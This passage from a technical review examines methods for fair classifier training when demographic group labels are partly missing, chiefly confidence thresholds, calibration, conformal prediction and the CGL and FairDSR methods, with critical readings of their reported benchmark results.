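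The group classifier can make the same error for many people. Suppose the features carry no information about group membership for 500 of the lender's 1,000 applicants, and each has a true probability of 0.6. The classifier gives 0.75 to half of them and 0.45 to the other half, and the lender approves 80% of the first half and 40% of the second. These 500 people should add nothing to the demographic parity gap, but with soft labels they add about 6 points. The penalty then makes approval harder for the first half and easier for the second to close a gap that does not exist. Assigning random labels below a threshold of 0.8 instead adds zero on average, with chance variation of about 2 points.

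A threshold helps here because the group classifier is wrong only in the middle of its range. It doesn't protect against confident mistakes. If the classifier predicts a 0.95 probability that someone is in group A and the true probability is 0.80, the person passes the threshold and gets the hard label A, which is off by 0.20, while the soft label is off by only 0.15. The threshold also doesn't solve selective non-response, because both the predictions and the group shares for the random draws come from the people who disclosed their group.

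Recalibrating the middle of the range separately would be better than randomising it. The slope there is zero, so each of the 500 applicants gets the probability 0.6, which has the same average effect as a random label but no chance variation. One regression line for all applicants would not be enough. If the other 500 have correct probabilities close to 0 or 1, they largely determine the line, and it removes only about a tenth of the false gap.

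The obstacle is the small number of known group labels. If the lender knows the groups of 50 of these 500 people, it can compare 25 from each half. The difference between their shares of group A has a standard error of about 14 points, and the group classifier predicts a difference of 30 points. The lender could probably tell that the predictions are too extreme, but not whether the right slope is zero or one half. With so few labels, random group labels are reasonable for the middle of the range if enough people fall in it for the chance differences to average out.

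## How is confidence measured, and where should the threshold lie?

Suppose a classifier assigns many people to groups with a confidence of 0.90, but only 80% of those labels are correct. A developer who trusts the labels accepts twice as many wrong ones as the confidence suggests. The right threshold therefore depends on what the confidence number means and how the developer computes it.

### Calibration

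A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If a group classifier labels 100 people with confidence 0.90 and gets 80 right, and labels another 100 with confidence 0.60 and gets 60 right, the error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

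Neural networks have usually been overconfident, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still describes overconfidence as typical. But Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared six types of network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found the three most recent underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher calibration error (0.094 against 0.038).

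A common repair is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. If the raw scores for groups A and B are 2.2 and 0, the probability of A is e^2.2/(e^2.2 + 1), or 0.90. With T = 1.5 it falls to 0.81. The developer picks the T that best fits labelled data. Hekler and colleagues found that this cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016, but that such repairs could make calibration worse when the new images differed strongly from the old ones. A developer who calibrates on people who disclosed their group and then labels people who did not may face the same problem.

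How much miscalibration matters depends on how the developer uses the confidence scores. With two groups, temperature scaling changes every score but keeps people in the same order. A developer who finds the threshold τ by searching on labelled data therefore selects the same people with or without scaling. A threshold fixed in advance at 0.80 selects different people after scaling, and soft labels use the probabilities directly, so both need good calibration.

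### Three measures for one applicant

The simplest measure of confidence, and the one CGL uses, is the highest softmax probability. Softmax converts raw scores into probabilities, so an applicant with raw scores of 2.2 and 0 has a confidence of 0.90.

FairDSR uses entropy over repeated dropout passes. Dropout switches off random parts of a network, normally only during training. Kenfack and colleagues leave it on while predicting, so each pass gives a slightly different answer. Suppose five passes put the probability of A at 0.97, 0.92, 0.55, 0.88 and 0.68. The average is 0.80, and its entropy is

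−0.80 · log 0.80 − 0.20 · log 0.20 = 0.50

The single prediction of 0.90 would have had an entropy of only 0.33. Predictions for this applicant vary between passes, which suggests that the 0.90 is partly due to chance in training.

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible groups instead of a probability. The developer picks an error rate ε, and the set contains the true group with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The common "split" version has four steps:

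1. Set aside n people with recorded groups whom the group classifier has not trained on.
2. Give each of them a score, one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to their true group.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new person, include every group whose probability is at least 1 − q.

With 19 people and ε = 0.10, q is the 18th-lowest score. If q is 0.35, a group needs a probability of at least 0.65 to be included, and the applicant's set is {A}. With ε = 0.05, q is the highest score. If q is 0.92, a probability of 0.08 is enough, so the set also includes B.

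| Measure | Value | Test for certainty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.90 | Above 0.80 | Certain |
| Entropy over five dropout passes | 0.50 | At most 0.45 | Uncertain |
| Conformal set, ε = 0.10 | {A} | Exactly one group | Certain |
| Conformal set, ε = 0.05 | {A, B} | Exactly one group | Uncertain |

With two groups, all three tests are confidence thresholds. Entropy falls as the higher of the two average probabilities rises, so an upper limit on entropy is a lower limit on that probability. Dropout adds only the averaging. Standard conformal sets contain every label whose probability is at least some constant c, as *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes. A person therefore gets exactly one group when the confidence exceeds the larger of c and 1 − c, which is 0.65 in the first case above and 0.92 in the second. The conformal method sets this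 threshold from data on people whose group is known, whereas a developer might otherwise pick it by hand.

The conformal guarantee covers the sets, not the labels that a developer would accept. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, analyse what happens when a user accepts only the single-label sets. A set with both groups is never wrong and an empty set always is, so the error rate among single-group sets is

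(ε − share of empty sets)/(share of single-group sets)

If ε is 0.05, and half of the people get both groups while nobody gets an empty set, then 10% of the accepted labels are wrong. A smaller ε is not always stricter, because lowering it can reduce the number of empty sets. For example, a group classifier that is right about 85% of people gives nearly everyone exactly one group at ε = 0.15. Some people get both groups below that value, and some get none above it.

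### How the three measures compared

Kenfack and colleagues tested all three methods on Adult, with random forests as the target classifier. They first replaced dropout entropy with the confidence of a single network, at thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The demographic gaps shrank, but accuracy fell so much that the trade-off curves were worse. They suspect that the single network was overconfident or underconfident in its wrong predictions. Conformal sets did better, with trade-off curves at ε = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 that beat those from trusting every predicted group. The smallest ε came close to dropout entropy.

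The comparison is better evidence about the quality of the probabilities than about the form of the test. FairDSR's best entropy limit on Adult was 0.30, equivalent to an average probability of 0.91, so the single network's threshold of 0.9 was nominally almost as strict. If, as the description suggests, the conformal test scored people by the predicted probability of their group, it was also a confidence threshold. But it used a separately calibrated group classifier and set its cut-off from labelled data, and either difference could explain the better result.

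Even without the consistency loss, FairDSR's trade-off curve on the Adult dataset was better than the one from trusting every predicted group label.

Dropout averaging doesn't guarantee calibration either. With two groups, entropy is always at least 1.39 times the probability of the less likely group, so FairDSR's mean entropy of 0.15 on Adult implies a mean confidence of at least 0.89. Its group classifier was correct for only 85% of people, which means it was overconfident by about 4 percentage points or more.

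### How CGL searches for τ

CGL picks τ on the fifth of the labelled people whom it holds out from training. Jung and colleagues choose the value that maximises

(right predictions with confidence above τ) + (wrong predictions with confidence of τ or less)

Suppose a classifier guesses which group each of ten people belongs to. It is right about the people with confidences 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.88, 0.82 and 0.69, and wrong about those with 0.91, 0.74, 0.61 and 0.55.

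| τ | Right predictions kept | Wrong predictions rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.65 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Two quite different thresholds tie for first place, which is likely to happen with few labelled people.

The rule also favours accepting predictions. Accepting those at a given confidence raises the total whenever more than half of them are right. With two groups, a calibrated classifier is right at least half of the time at every confidence, so with plenty of labelled people the search would choose τ = 0.5 and accept every prediction. CGL would then be ordinary pseudo-labelling. A higher τ can come only from chance or from a classifier that is wrong more than half of the time at low confidence. With the four groups of UTKFace, the highest probability can be as low as 0.25, so more predictions can be rejected. A calibrated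 classifier would still give τ = 0.5, and an overconfident one would give a higher value.

For two equal groups, the bound that Jung and colleagues derived from each person's influence on the gap is 0.75. It differs from the threshold in CGL's search because the two methods penalize mistakes differently. Chow's rule, as Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe it, rejects a prediction when its highest probability is below 1 − r, where r is the penalty for rejecting a prediction divided by the penalty for accepting a wrong one. CGL's search corresponds to r = 1/2 and the bound to r = 1/4. Neither value of r comes from the accuracy or disparity of the final model.

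On UTKFace, the group classifier gave over 65% of its predictions a confidence above 0.9. With the best threshold τ, confidence separated right from wrong predictions with 85.43% accuracy. Trusting every prediction would score the same as the group classifier's own accuracy, which was 77.7% when a tenth of the images had group labels, 82.8% with a quarter and 86.1% with half. Jung and colleagues do not give the share of labels behind the 85.43%. If it was a tenth, the threshold added almost 8 points, but with more labels it would have added much less. The least confident predictions were for photographs with unusual lighting or angles or poor quality, which people would also find hard to classify.

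Jung and colleagues also varied the threshold τ, using MFD as the fair training method and a tenth of the group labels. Accuracy was highest and the largest equal opportunity gap was smallest at intermediate thresholds, and the value found by the search was close to the best one. In the main experiments with the same method and share of labels, the gap was 37 points with random labels for everyone, 36 with pseudo-group labels for everyone and 27 with CGL.

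The caption of the figure showing this sweep reverses the meaning of τ. It equates τ = 1 with pseudo-labelling and τ ≤ 0.25 with random labels. In the algorithm, τ = 1 makes every label random because no confidence exceeds 1, while a τ below 0.25 accepts every prediction. The sweep also averages only two runs and keeps the weight of the fairness penalty fixed. Raising τ adds random labels, which weakens the penalty's effect, so part of the curve may reflect a weaker penalty rather than a change in label quality.

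### Choosing the threshold from a target error rate

A developer could instead choose a tolerable share of wrong labels and use the data to set the cut-off. In *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) do this for machine-generated labels in general. They criticise rule-of-thumb confidence thresholds for offering no guarantee about the labels that pass.

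The method checks predictions against a small calibration set with known labels. It accepts as many new labels as it can while keeping the estimated share of wrong ones below a limit α. Suppose the group classifier mislabels 5 of the 200 people in the calibration set with confidence above 0.80. Of 900 people without a recorded group, 600 have labels with confidence above 0.80. With one more mistake added as a margin, confident errors make up an estimated 6/201, or 3.0%, of all labels. The developer accepts two thirds of the labels, so the estimated error rate among accepted labels is 3.0% divided by two thirds, or 4.5%, which is below a limit of 5%.

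The guarantee holds on average, provided the calibration set and the new data come from the same population. In a test with a 10% error limit, 72.8% of the labels from an ImageNet classifier that was wrong 22.9% of the time passed the threshold, and 9.98% of those were wrong. These experiments used 1,000 calibration examples. In a test on medical exam questions, results varied noticeably more from run to run with only 100 examples, which is the total number of group labels the lender has.

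Such a limit alone is not enough for fair training, because the measured gap also depends on which people get the wrong labels.

### Why the best threshold varies by dataset

Kenfack and colleagues used a tenth of the training data to search for the best entropy limit H between 0.1 and 0.7. The table shows the best value for four datasets. LSAC contains law school records used to predict who will pass the bar exam, with sex as the group.

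| Dataset | Group classifier's accuracy | Mean entropy | Best H | Equivalent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85% | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| CelebA | 83% | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| COMPAS | 72% | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| LSAC | 55% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The best entropy limit, H, is higher when the mean entropy is higher. On Adult, the features predict sex well, so a strict limit still leaves many people to train on. On COMPAS, they predict race less well, and the dataset has only about 6,000 people. Lowering H on COMPAS reduced the fairness gap but also accuracy, because FairDSR removes everyone whose entropy is above H from the training data.

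In LSAC, the extreme case, the lowest entropy for anyone in the dataset was 0.62, equivalent to a confidence of 0.69, so the entropy limit that worked best on Adult would have removed everyone. At H = 0.66, the remaining labels come from a group classifier that does little better than a coin flip. That limit keeps enough data for the main task but does not select people whose group is known. It does little harm on LSAC, where an unconstrained model had a demographic parity gap of only 1.4 points.

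These values therefore don't carry over to methods that keep uncertain people in the main loss. CGL loses no training examples when τ is raised, and neither would a method that only exempted people from the penalty. Such methods could use a stricter threshold on COMPAS, though the penalty would then be calculated from fewer people.

Tuning H requires data on some people whose group and outcome are both recorded, because a developer needs both to compare trade-off curves. Each of FairDSR's two starting datasets lacks one of these, so Kenfack and colleagues assume there is also a small dataset with both.

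### Predicting the damage from a threshold

Kurbucz studies a simpler setting, in which regression is used to estimate the difference in an outcome between two groups after adjusting for control variables such as age. In this setting, an analyst can calculate how much a threshold would distort the estimate before using it. The results do not cover training classifiers.

Let p̃ be the part of the group probability that the controls don't explain, and h̃ the same for the hard label. The attenuation factor is

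κ = E[h̃ · p̃]/E[h̃²]

With hard labels, the estimated difference is κ times the true one. Without controls, κ is one minus the sum of the shares of people wrongly included in each group, the same multiplier as for random labelling errors. When everyone's probability is 0.9 or 0.1, κ is 0.8, and a true difference of 15 points is estimated as 12. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, κ is 0.4 and the estimate is 6.

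Calculating κ requires no true group labels beyond those used to train and calibrate the group classifier. But the probabilities must be calibrated at every value of the controls, not just on average. An analyst can test this on the labelled people by regressing the recorded group on the probability and the controls. If the controls still help to predict the group, the condition fails. The formula also assumes that, among people with the same group and controls, the outcome is unrelated to the group probability.

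In simulations with 3,000 people that met these conditions, Kurbucz kept only people above a confidence threshold and gave them hard labels. The true difference was 1. The mean squared error fell from 0.45 at a threshold of 0.55 to 0.08 at 0.75, then rose to 21.9 at 0.95, where only 57 people remained on average. Giving everyone soft labels produced an error of 0.05, which was lower than with hard labels at any threshold.

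Soft labels are not always the best choice, however, so Kurbucz proposes a diagnostic for choosing among three estimates:

1. Measure V*, the variance of the group probability that the controls leave unexplained. If V* is near zero, the probabilities add almost nothing to what the controls already show.
2. Calculate κ for each candidate threshold.
3. Use V* to work out the standard error of the soft estimate. If it is larger than that of a regression on the labelled people alone, use the labelled-only estimate.
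4. Otherwise, use soft labels if κ is far from 1 at every threshold. If κ is close to 1, hard labels are acceptable too, though Kurbucz still prefers soft ones.

In another simulation, with 500 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled people, the soft estimate's mean squared error was between 1.7 and 394 times that of the labelled-only estimate across five settings. Kurbucz writes that soft labels did better in the most favourable setting, but by the table's own definition the labelled-only estimate did better in all five.

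It also performed best on the Adult dataset. The "group" in this test was people earning over $50,000, and the outcome was years of education, adjusted for age, sex and working hours. The regression on everyone's true data gave a difference of 2.02 years.

| Labelled people | Error, labelled-only | Error, soft labels | Error, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.18 |
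| 2,000 | 0.02 | 1.47 | 0.05 |

The errors are mean squared errors over 30 random splits. Soft labels overstated the difference by about a year, and this bias grew from 0.87 to 1.19 years as the number of labelled people rose. Kurbucz attributes the bias to the difficulty of estimating what the controls explain, but that does not easily account for the growth. A likelier cause is that the group classifier used occupation, which predicts education even among people with similar incomes. The outcome is then related to the group probability within each group, which violates the formula's assumption. The diagnostic would still have picked the right estimate, because the soft estimate also varied more between splits. But it compares standard errors, so with enough unlabelled people it could favour soft labels despite the bias.

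The labelled-only estimate does well here because 500 people are enough to estimate a single difference precisely. A classifier trained on the same 500 people would also have to learn its main task from them.

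## How much accuracy is saved, and at what cost in disparity?

Relaxing the fairness penalty is worthwhile only if the resulting model is more accurate than other models with the same disparity, and by more than accuracy usually varies between training runs.

### How Jung and colleagues tested CGL

Jung and colleagues hid group labels in several datasets and measured how fair a model they could still train.

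| Dataset | Size | Prediction | Group | Group labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | Over 20,000 photographs | Age class (three) | Ethnicity (four) | 10% to 80% |
| CelebA | About 200,000 photographs | Blond hair | Sex | 1% to 25% |
| COMPAS | 5,000 defendants | Reoffending | White or not | 10% to 80% |

They compared four ways of handling people without a group label: leaving them out, giving them all random labels, trusting every pseudo-group label, and using CGL. They ran three fair training methods, MFD, LBC and FairHSIC, on each version of the data. FairHSIC penalises statistical dependence between a network's internal features and the group, as measured by the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).

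The results depend on the strength of the penalty as well as on the labels, so Jung and colleagues needed a rule for choosing the strength. For MFD they tried eight strengths between 10 and 30,000. Among the models that kept at least 95% of the ordinary model's accuracy, they reported the one with the smallest worst-case equal opportunity gap. On COMPAS they lowered the minimum to 90%. The ordinary model is 80.3% accurate on UTKFace, so a model had to be at least 76.3% accurate there to qualify.

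Under this rule, accuracy above the floor does not count. A model with 77% accuracy and a gap of 27 points would rank above one with 82% accuracy and a gap of 28 points. The gaps are therefore a better basis for comparison than small differences in accuracy.

When no setting reaches the floor, the rule is to report the most accurate one. This happened with MFD trained only on the labelled tenth of UTKFace, which reached 73.9% accuracy. CGL was 8.2 points more accurate, and its gap was 8.8 points smaller. Jung and colleagues highlight this result in their introduction, but it compares CGL's fairest acceptable model with MFD's most accurate one.

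### CGL on photographs

The clearest evidence for CGL comes from MFD on UTKFace. With all the true group labels, the worst-case equal opportunity gap was 24.0 ± 1.6 percentage points (mean and standard deviation over four runs).

| Group labels known | Labelled people only | Random labels | Pseudo-group labels | CGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26.3 ± 3.6 | 25.5 ± 1.7 | 25.8 ± 2.9 | 24.5 ± 2.1 |
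| 50% | 26.8 ± 2.6 | 29.3 ± 4.7 | 27.5 ± 0.9 | 24.3 ± 2.2 |
| 25% | 32.5 ± 2.9 | 36.5 ± 0.5 | 32.8 ± 3.8 | 26.3 ± 3.5 |
| 10% | 36.0 ± 2.9 | 37.3 ± 3.2 | 35.8 ± 4.5 | 27.3 ± 2.8 |

With a tenth of the labels, CGL's gap was 8.5 points smaller than that of pseudo-group labels, with a standard error of 2.6 points. Each method's gap is an average of four runs, so the standard error of the difference is √((s₁² + s₂²)/4), where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. CGL was also more accurate (82.2% against 79.2%).

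CGL with a tenth of the true group labels was 1.0 point more accurate than MFD with all of them, but its gap between groups was 3.3 points wider. A slightly weaker fairness penalty would have the same effect, and CGL's random labels do weaken the penalty.

The other fair training methods gained less from CGL. With a tenth of the labels, CGL reduced FairHSIC's gap from 33.5 to 32.5 points and LBC's from 36.5 to 34.0. Neither difference reaches two standard errors. But over all methods and label shares on UTKFace, CGL had a smaller gap than pseudo-group labels in 11 of 12 comparisons.

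On CelebA, CGL narrowed the gap relative to pseudo-labels in 9 of 12 comparisons, and the three exceptions all involved FairHSIC. Its largest gain was with LBC and a tenth of the labels, where the gap fell from 26.1 points with pseudo-labels to 17.5 with CGL, while accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.4%. True labels gave a gap of 23.6 points. However, these figures are averages of only two runs, and the pseudo-label gap had a standard deviation of 6.1 points, so they are weak evidence that CGL narrows the gap more than true labels do.

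The MFD results on CelebA also show when discarding unlabelled people is a reasonable choice. Each cell gives accuracy and the worst-case gap.

| Group labels known | Labelled people only | Pseudo-group labels | CGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 89.0%, 7.8 | 90.5%, 9.4 | 89.9%, 8.1 |
| 10% | 89.0%, 5.8 | 90.7%, 10.3 | 90.9%, 7.2 |
| 5% | 87.5%, 6.7 | 90.6%, 9.2 | 90.5%, 7.8 |
| 1% | 82.5%, 15.6 | 90.6%, 11.4 | 90.1%, 10.8 |

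With at least 5% of the CelebA labels, training on only the labelled photographs gave the smallest gap and lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Even 5% of CelebA is several thousand photographs, which is enough to learn whether someone is blond. This approach failed on both the gap and accuracy only at 1%, with at most 2,000 photographs. On UTKFace, 10% of the labels left a similar number of photographs for a harder task.

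### CGL on COMPAS

CGL's advantage is smaller on COMPAS. With MFD and a tenth of the labels, it had a gap of 13.6 points and an accuracy of 63.6%, compared with 15.6 points and 64.3% for pseudo-group labels. The difference in the gap was similar with FairHSIC. Each difference is about one standard error, though CGL had the smaller gap in all eight comparisons using these two methods.

To check whether CGL was merely giving up accuracy for fairness, Jung and colleagues plotted accuracy against the gap for MFD at many penalty strengths, again with a tenth of the labels. CGL had a better trade-off curve than pseudo-group labels. The curves are stronger evidence than a single pair of models because they compare the methods at the same gap.

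Training on the labelled people alone gave even smaller gaps but lower accuracy. With FairHSIC and a tenth of the labels, the gap was 9.4 points and accuracy was 59.0%, nearly 5 points below CGL's. The two results are connected, because the predictions of a model that has learned little about who will reoffend can differ little between groups.

The results with adversarial debiasing are the least favourable to CGL. Jung and colleagues report them only for COMPAS because the method worked poorly on photographs. With all the true labels, the worst-case gap was 12.7 ± 3.0 points.

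| Group labels known | Labelled people only | Random labels | Pseudo-group labels | CGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16.3 ± 2.4 | 12.4 ± 2.1 | 16.2 ± 3.8 | 13.8 ± 5.0 |
| 50% | 14.4 ± 1.5 | 13.5 ± 1.4 | 15.7 ± 4.7 | 14.7 ± 5.3 |
| 25% | 12.6 ± 2.1 | 16.0 ± 1.9 | 14.0 ± 2.7 | 18.0 ± 0.3 |
| 10% | 8.5 ± 2.2 | 15.7 ± 2.3 | 19.6 ± 0.9 | 13.2 ± 3.8 |

CGL never had the smallest gap, and with a quarter of the labels it had the largest. Jung and colleagues attribute that result to the method's sensitivity to wrong group labels. But assigning everyone a random label gave smaller gaps than CGL in three of the four rows, even though random labels are wrong more often than CGL's.

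Noise is a simpler explanation. CGL's standard deviation was 5.3 points with half of the labels and 0.3 with a quarter, which shows that four runs give a poor estimate of the spread. Averaged over the four rows, the gap was 14.9 points for CGL, 14.4 for random labels and 16.3 for pseudo-group labels. With adversarial debiasing, then, replacing random labels with the group classifier's confident guesses made little difference.

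### Adding photographs without group labels

If CGL works, a developer can add data that never had group labels. Jung and colleagues tested this with FairFace, which contains 108,501 face photographs. They removed photographs of ethnic groups missing from their version of UTKFace, leaving 73,377, and kept the age labels but not the ethnicity labels. They trained the group classifier on all 20,813 UTKFace training photographs, used CGL to assign group labels to the FairFace photographs, and ran MFD on the combined set.

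| Training | Photographs | Accuracy | Average gap | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | UTKFace | 80.29% | 20.17 | 39.0 |
| MFD | UTKFace | 83.46% | 16.67 | 25.0 |
| Ordinary | UTKFace and FairFace | 81.15% | 15.67 | 24.0 |
| MFD with CGL | UTKFace and FairFace | 84.38% | 13.00 | 19.5 |

By these figures, the extra photographs and CGL together raised MFD's accuracy by 0.9 points and cut its worst-case gap by 5.5.

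However, the two middle rows are probably swapped. In the appendix, MFD with all of UTKFace's true group labels has an accuracy of 81.15%, an average gap of 15.67 and a worst-case gap of 24.0. The third row has exactly the same values, but it is supposed to describe ordinary training on more data. If the rows are swapped, the rise from 80.3% to 83.5% comes from the extra photographs and not from fair training, which by itself adds only 0.9 points.

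| Change | Effect as printed | Effect if the rows are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Add FairFace to ordinary training | +0.9 accuracy, −15.0 gap | +3.2 accuracy, −14.0 gap |
| Add FairFace and CGL to MFD | +0.9 accuracy, −5.5 gap | +3.2 accuracy, −4.5 gap |
| Add MFD and CGL to the combined data | +3.2 accuracy, −4.5 gap | +0.9 accuracy, −5.5 gap |

On either reading, most of the reduction in the gap came from the extra data. Ordinary training on both collections, without any group labels or fairness penalty, cut the gap from 39 points to 24 or 25. MFD with CGL cut it by another 4.5 to 5.5 points and also raised accuracy.

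We don't know how much of that last step depends on the confidence threshold, because Jung and colleagues did not run MFD on the combined data with plain pseudo-group labels or with random ones. They also give no standard deviations here. In their other UTKFace experiments with MFD and CGL, these were between 2 and 3.5 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

### FairDSR on Adult and COMPAS

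Kenfack and colleagues hid the group labels of some people, trained the target classifier on 70% of them, and tested it on the other 30% using their true group labels. The main results are for logistic regression, with each method set to reach the smallest gap it could. All figures are averages over seven runs, with standard deviations, in percent or percentage points.

**Adult** (income, by sex)

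| Training | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 85.1 ± 0.8 | 17.1 ± 0.4 | 8.8 ± 3.3 | 9.1 ± 3.0 |
| True group labels | 82.9 ± 0.2 | 0.5 ± 0.4 | 2.1 ± 1.4 | 1.7 ± 0.7 |
| Pseudo-group labels | 82.9 ± 0.2 | 0.9 ± 0.5 | 2.4 ± 1.4 | 1.9 ± 1.7 |
| CGL | 83.4 ± 0.2 | 0.9 ± 0.6 | 2.7 ± 2.0 | 2.6 ± 1.6 |
| FairDSR, certain | 83.0 ± 0.4 | 0.7 ± 0.5 | 1.5 ± 1.0 | 1.8 ± 1.6 |
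| FairDSR, weighted | 84.6 ± 0.3 | 3.2 ± 1.3 | 5.0 ± 3.3 | 2.7 ± 1.9 |

**COMPAS** (reoffending, by race)

| Training | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 68.1 ± 1.1 | 28.5 ± 2.6 | 32.5 ± 2.9 | 32.5 ± 2.9 |
| True group labels | 63.4 ± 0.9 | 3.2 ± 1.1 | 3.9 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 1.6 |
| Pseudo-group labels | 63.4 ± 0.5 | 4.9 ± 0.8 | 9.9 ± 3.6 | 8.0 ± 2.2 |
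| CGL | 61.2 ± 1.9 | 3.2 ± 1.4 | 6.5 ± 1.9 | 6.5 ± 2.7 |
| FairDSR, certain | 67.6 ± 0.9 | 8.5 ± 1.6 | 6.7 ± 3.9 | 7.4 ± 3.4 |
| FairDSR, weighted | 67.2 ± 0.9 | 2.7 ± 1.6 | 6.9 ± 3.8 | 8.3 ± 3.5 |

Kenfack and colleagues define the equalized odds gap as the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates, so it cannot be smaller than the equal opportunity gap, which is the gap in true positive rates alone. In several rows, however, it is smaller. The columns may therefore come from models trained under different constraints, in which case the single accuracy figure cannot belong to all of them. On COMPAS, the certain variant also has exactly the same four standard deviations as the variant trained only on uncertain people, which suggests a copying error.

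On Adult, the certain variant, pseudo-group labels and true labels differ by 0.1 points in accuracy and by at most 0.4 in parity gaps, which is within the noise. CGL is 0.4 points more accurate than the certain variant, with no measurable difference in any gap. Kenfack and colleagues write that their method significantly outperforms CGL on every dataset, but these figures do not support that claim for Adult.

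The weighted variant is 1.6 points more accurate than the certain one, but its parity gap is 2.5 points wider. Both differences are more than four standard errors. The weighted variant achieves a better trade-off than choosing at random between the unconstrained and true-label models for each person. Using the unconstrained model for 16% of people and the true-label model for the rest would give the same parity gap of 3.2 points, but an accuracy of 83.3%, which is 1.3 points below the weighted variant's 84.6%.

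On COMPAS, the certain variant gains 4.2 points of accuracy over pseudo-group labels, but its parity gap is 3.6 points wider. It does better on the same mixing test. Using the unconstrained model for 21% of people and the true-label model for the rest would give a parity gap of 8.5 points and an accuracy of 64.4%, compared with the certain variant's 67.6%.

The weighted variant does better still, with accuracy within noise of the certain variant's and a parity gap 5.8 points smaller. This reverses the pattern on Adult, where weighting gave the larger gap. Kenfack and colleagues say that weighting generally improves accuracy but reduces fairness, and they don't explain the reversal.

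Beating a random mixture of the strictest model and the unconstrained one is only a minimum standard, because a model trained on true labels under a looser constraint may beat it too.

Kenfack and colleagues also compared methods that use no group labels. Most of these try to improve results for whichever people the model serves worst. They left parity gaps of 16 to 30 points on Adult and about 28 to 29 on COMPAS, much larger than the gaps left by methods that guess the group. Methods that guess the group can work with few labels. On Adult, FairDSR's curve stayed above that of pseudo-group labels when only 3% of people, about 1,465, had recorded groups.

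### Does FairDSR beat true group labels?

Kenfack and colleagues report that FairDSR can outperform training on true group labels in most of their benchmarks. Each entry in the table is the "certain" variant's result minus the true-label result, with the standard error of the difference in brackets. The variant is better on every measure if the accuracy difference is positive and the differences in the other columns are negative.

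| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | +0.1 (0.2) | +0.2 (0.2) | −0.6 (0.7) | +0.1 (0.7) |
| Adult, neural network | +1.7 (0.4) | +0.3 (0.3) | −2.1 (0.9) | +1.0 (0.7) |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | +4.2 (0.5) | +5.3 (0.7) | +2.8 (1.7) | +3.3 (1.4) |
| CelebA, logistic regression | +1.1 (under 0.1) | −0.5 (0.2) | −1.7 (0.5) | −1.0 (0.5) |
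| LSAC, logistic regression | +0.9 (0.3) | −0.3 (0.2) | −0.2 (0.1) | −2.3 (0.6) |

CelebA supports the claim most strongly, since the certain variant is ahead on every measure. LSAC looks similar, but it had little disparity to correct. On Adult, the result is a tie with logistic regression, but with a small neural network the certain variant is more accurate at about the same parity gap.

On COMPAS, the certain variant is more accurate than the true-label model (67.6% against 63.4%), but its parity gap is more than twice as wide (8.5 points against 3.2), and its other two gaps are also wider. The weighted variant is 3.8 points more accurate than the true-label model with no measurable difference in parity, but its equalized odds gap is 4.2 points wider, a difference of almost three standard errors. Whether the weighted variant is better than the true-label model depends on which gap matters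 for the decision.

The trade-off curves are more favourable to FairDSR. Kenfack and colleagues varied the strength of the constraint under exponentiated gradient and took the median of seven runs at each setting. They report that FairDSR's certain variant gave a better curve than true labels with random forests, logistic regression and boosted trees. With adversarial debiasing, it gave the better curve on Adult, but true labels did on COMPAS.

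In theory, it is surprising for dropping people and guessing labels to beat using true labels, because true labels already lead to the best group-blind rule when there is enough data and the model is flexible enough.

If two applicants have the same features but belong to different groups, true group labels push the model in opposite directions for them. This adds noise, which can lower accuracy when there is little data. The COMPAS training set had only about 3,400 people before filtering, so avoiding this noise may explain part of the accuracy gain there. It is a poor explanation for CelebA, which has about 200,000 images.

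The CelebA results also cast doubt on the role of uncertainty. Plain pseudo-group labels reached an accuracy of 80.0% with a parity gap of 0.8 points, compared with 78.2% and the same gap for true labels. The certain variant reached 79.3%. A developer could get most of the accuracy gain over true labels by trusting every guess, and selecting only people whose groups were guessed confidently gave up some of that gain for a slightly smaller gap in parity. The standard deviation reported for the pseudo-label gap, 3.6 points, is impossible for seven non-negative values that average 0.8, so at least one of the two numbers is wrong.

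### Wrong labels compared with missing ones

A developer who lacks a person's group label can leave that person out of the fairness penalty or guess the label and risk being wrong. *FairSplit* compares the harm from missing labels with the harm from wrong ones on CelebA, where the task is to predict whether annotators called a face attractive and the group is sex. The method divides a network's internal features into a part used for prediction and a part meant to hold information about the group, and uses HSIC to make the first part independent of the group. People with missing labels still count in the main loss, so they are exempt only from the penalty, and they are chosen at random.

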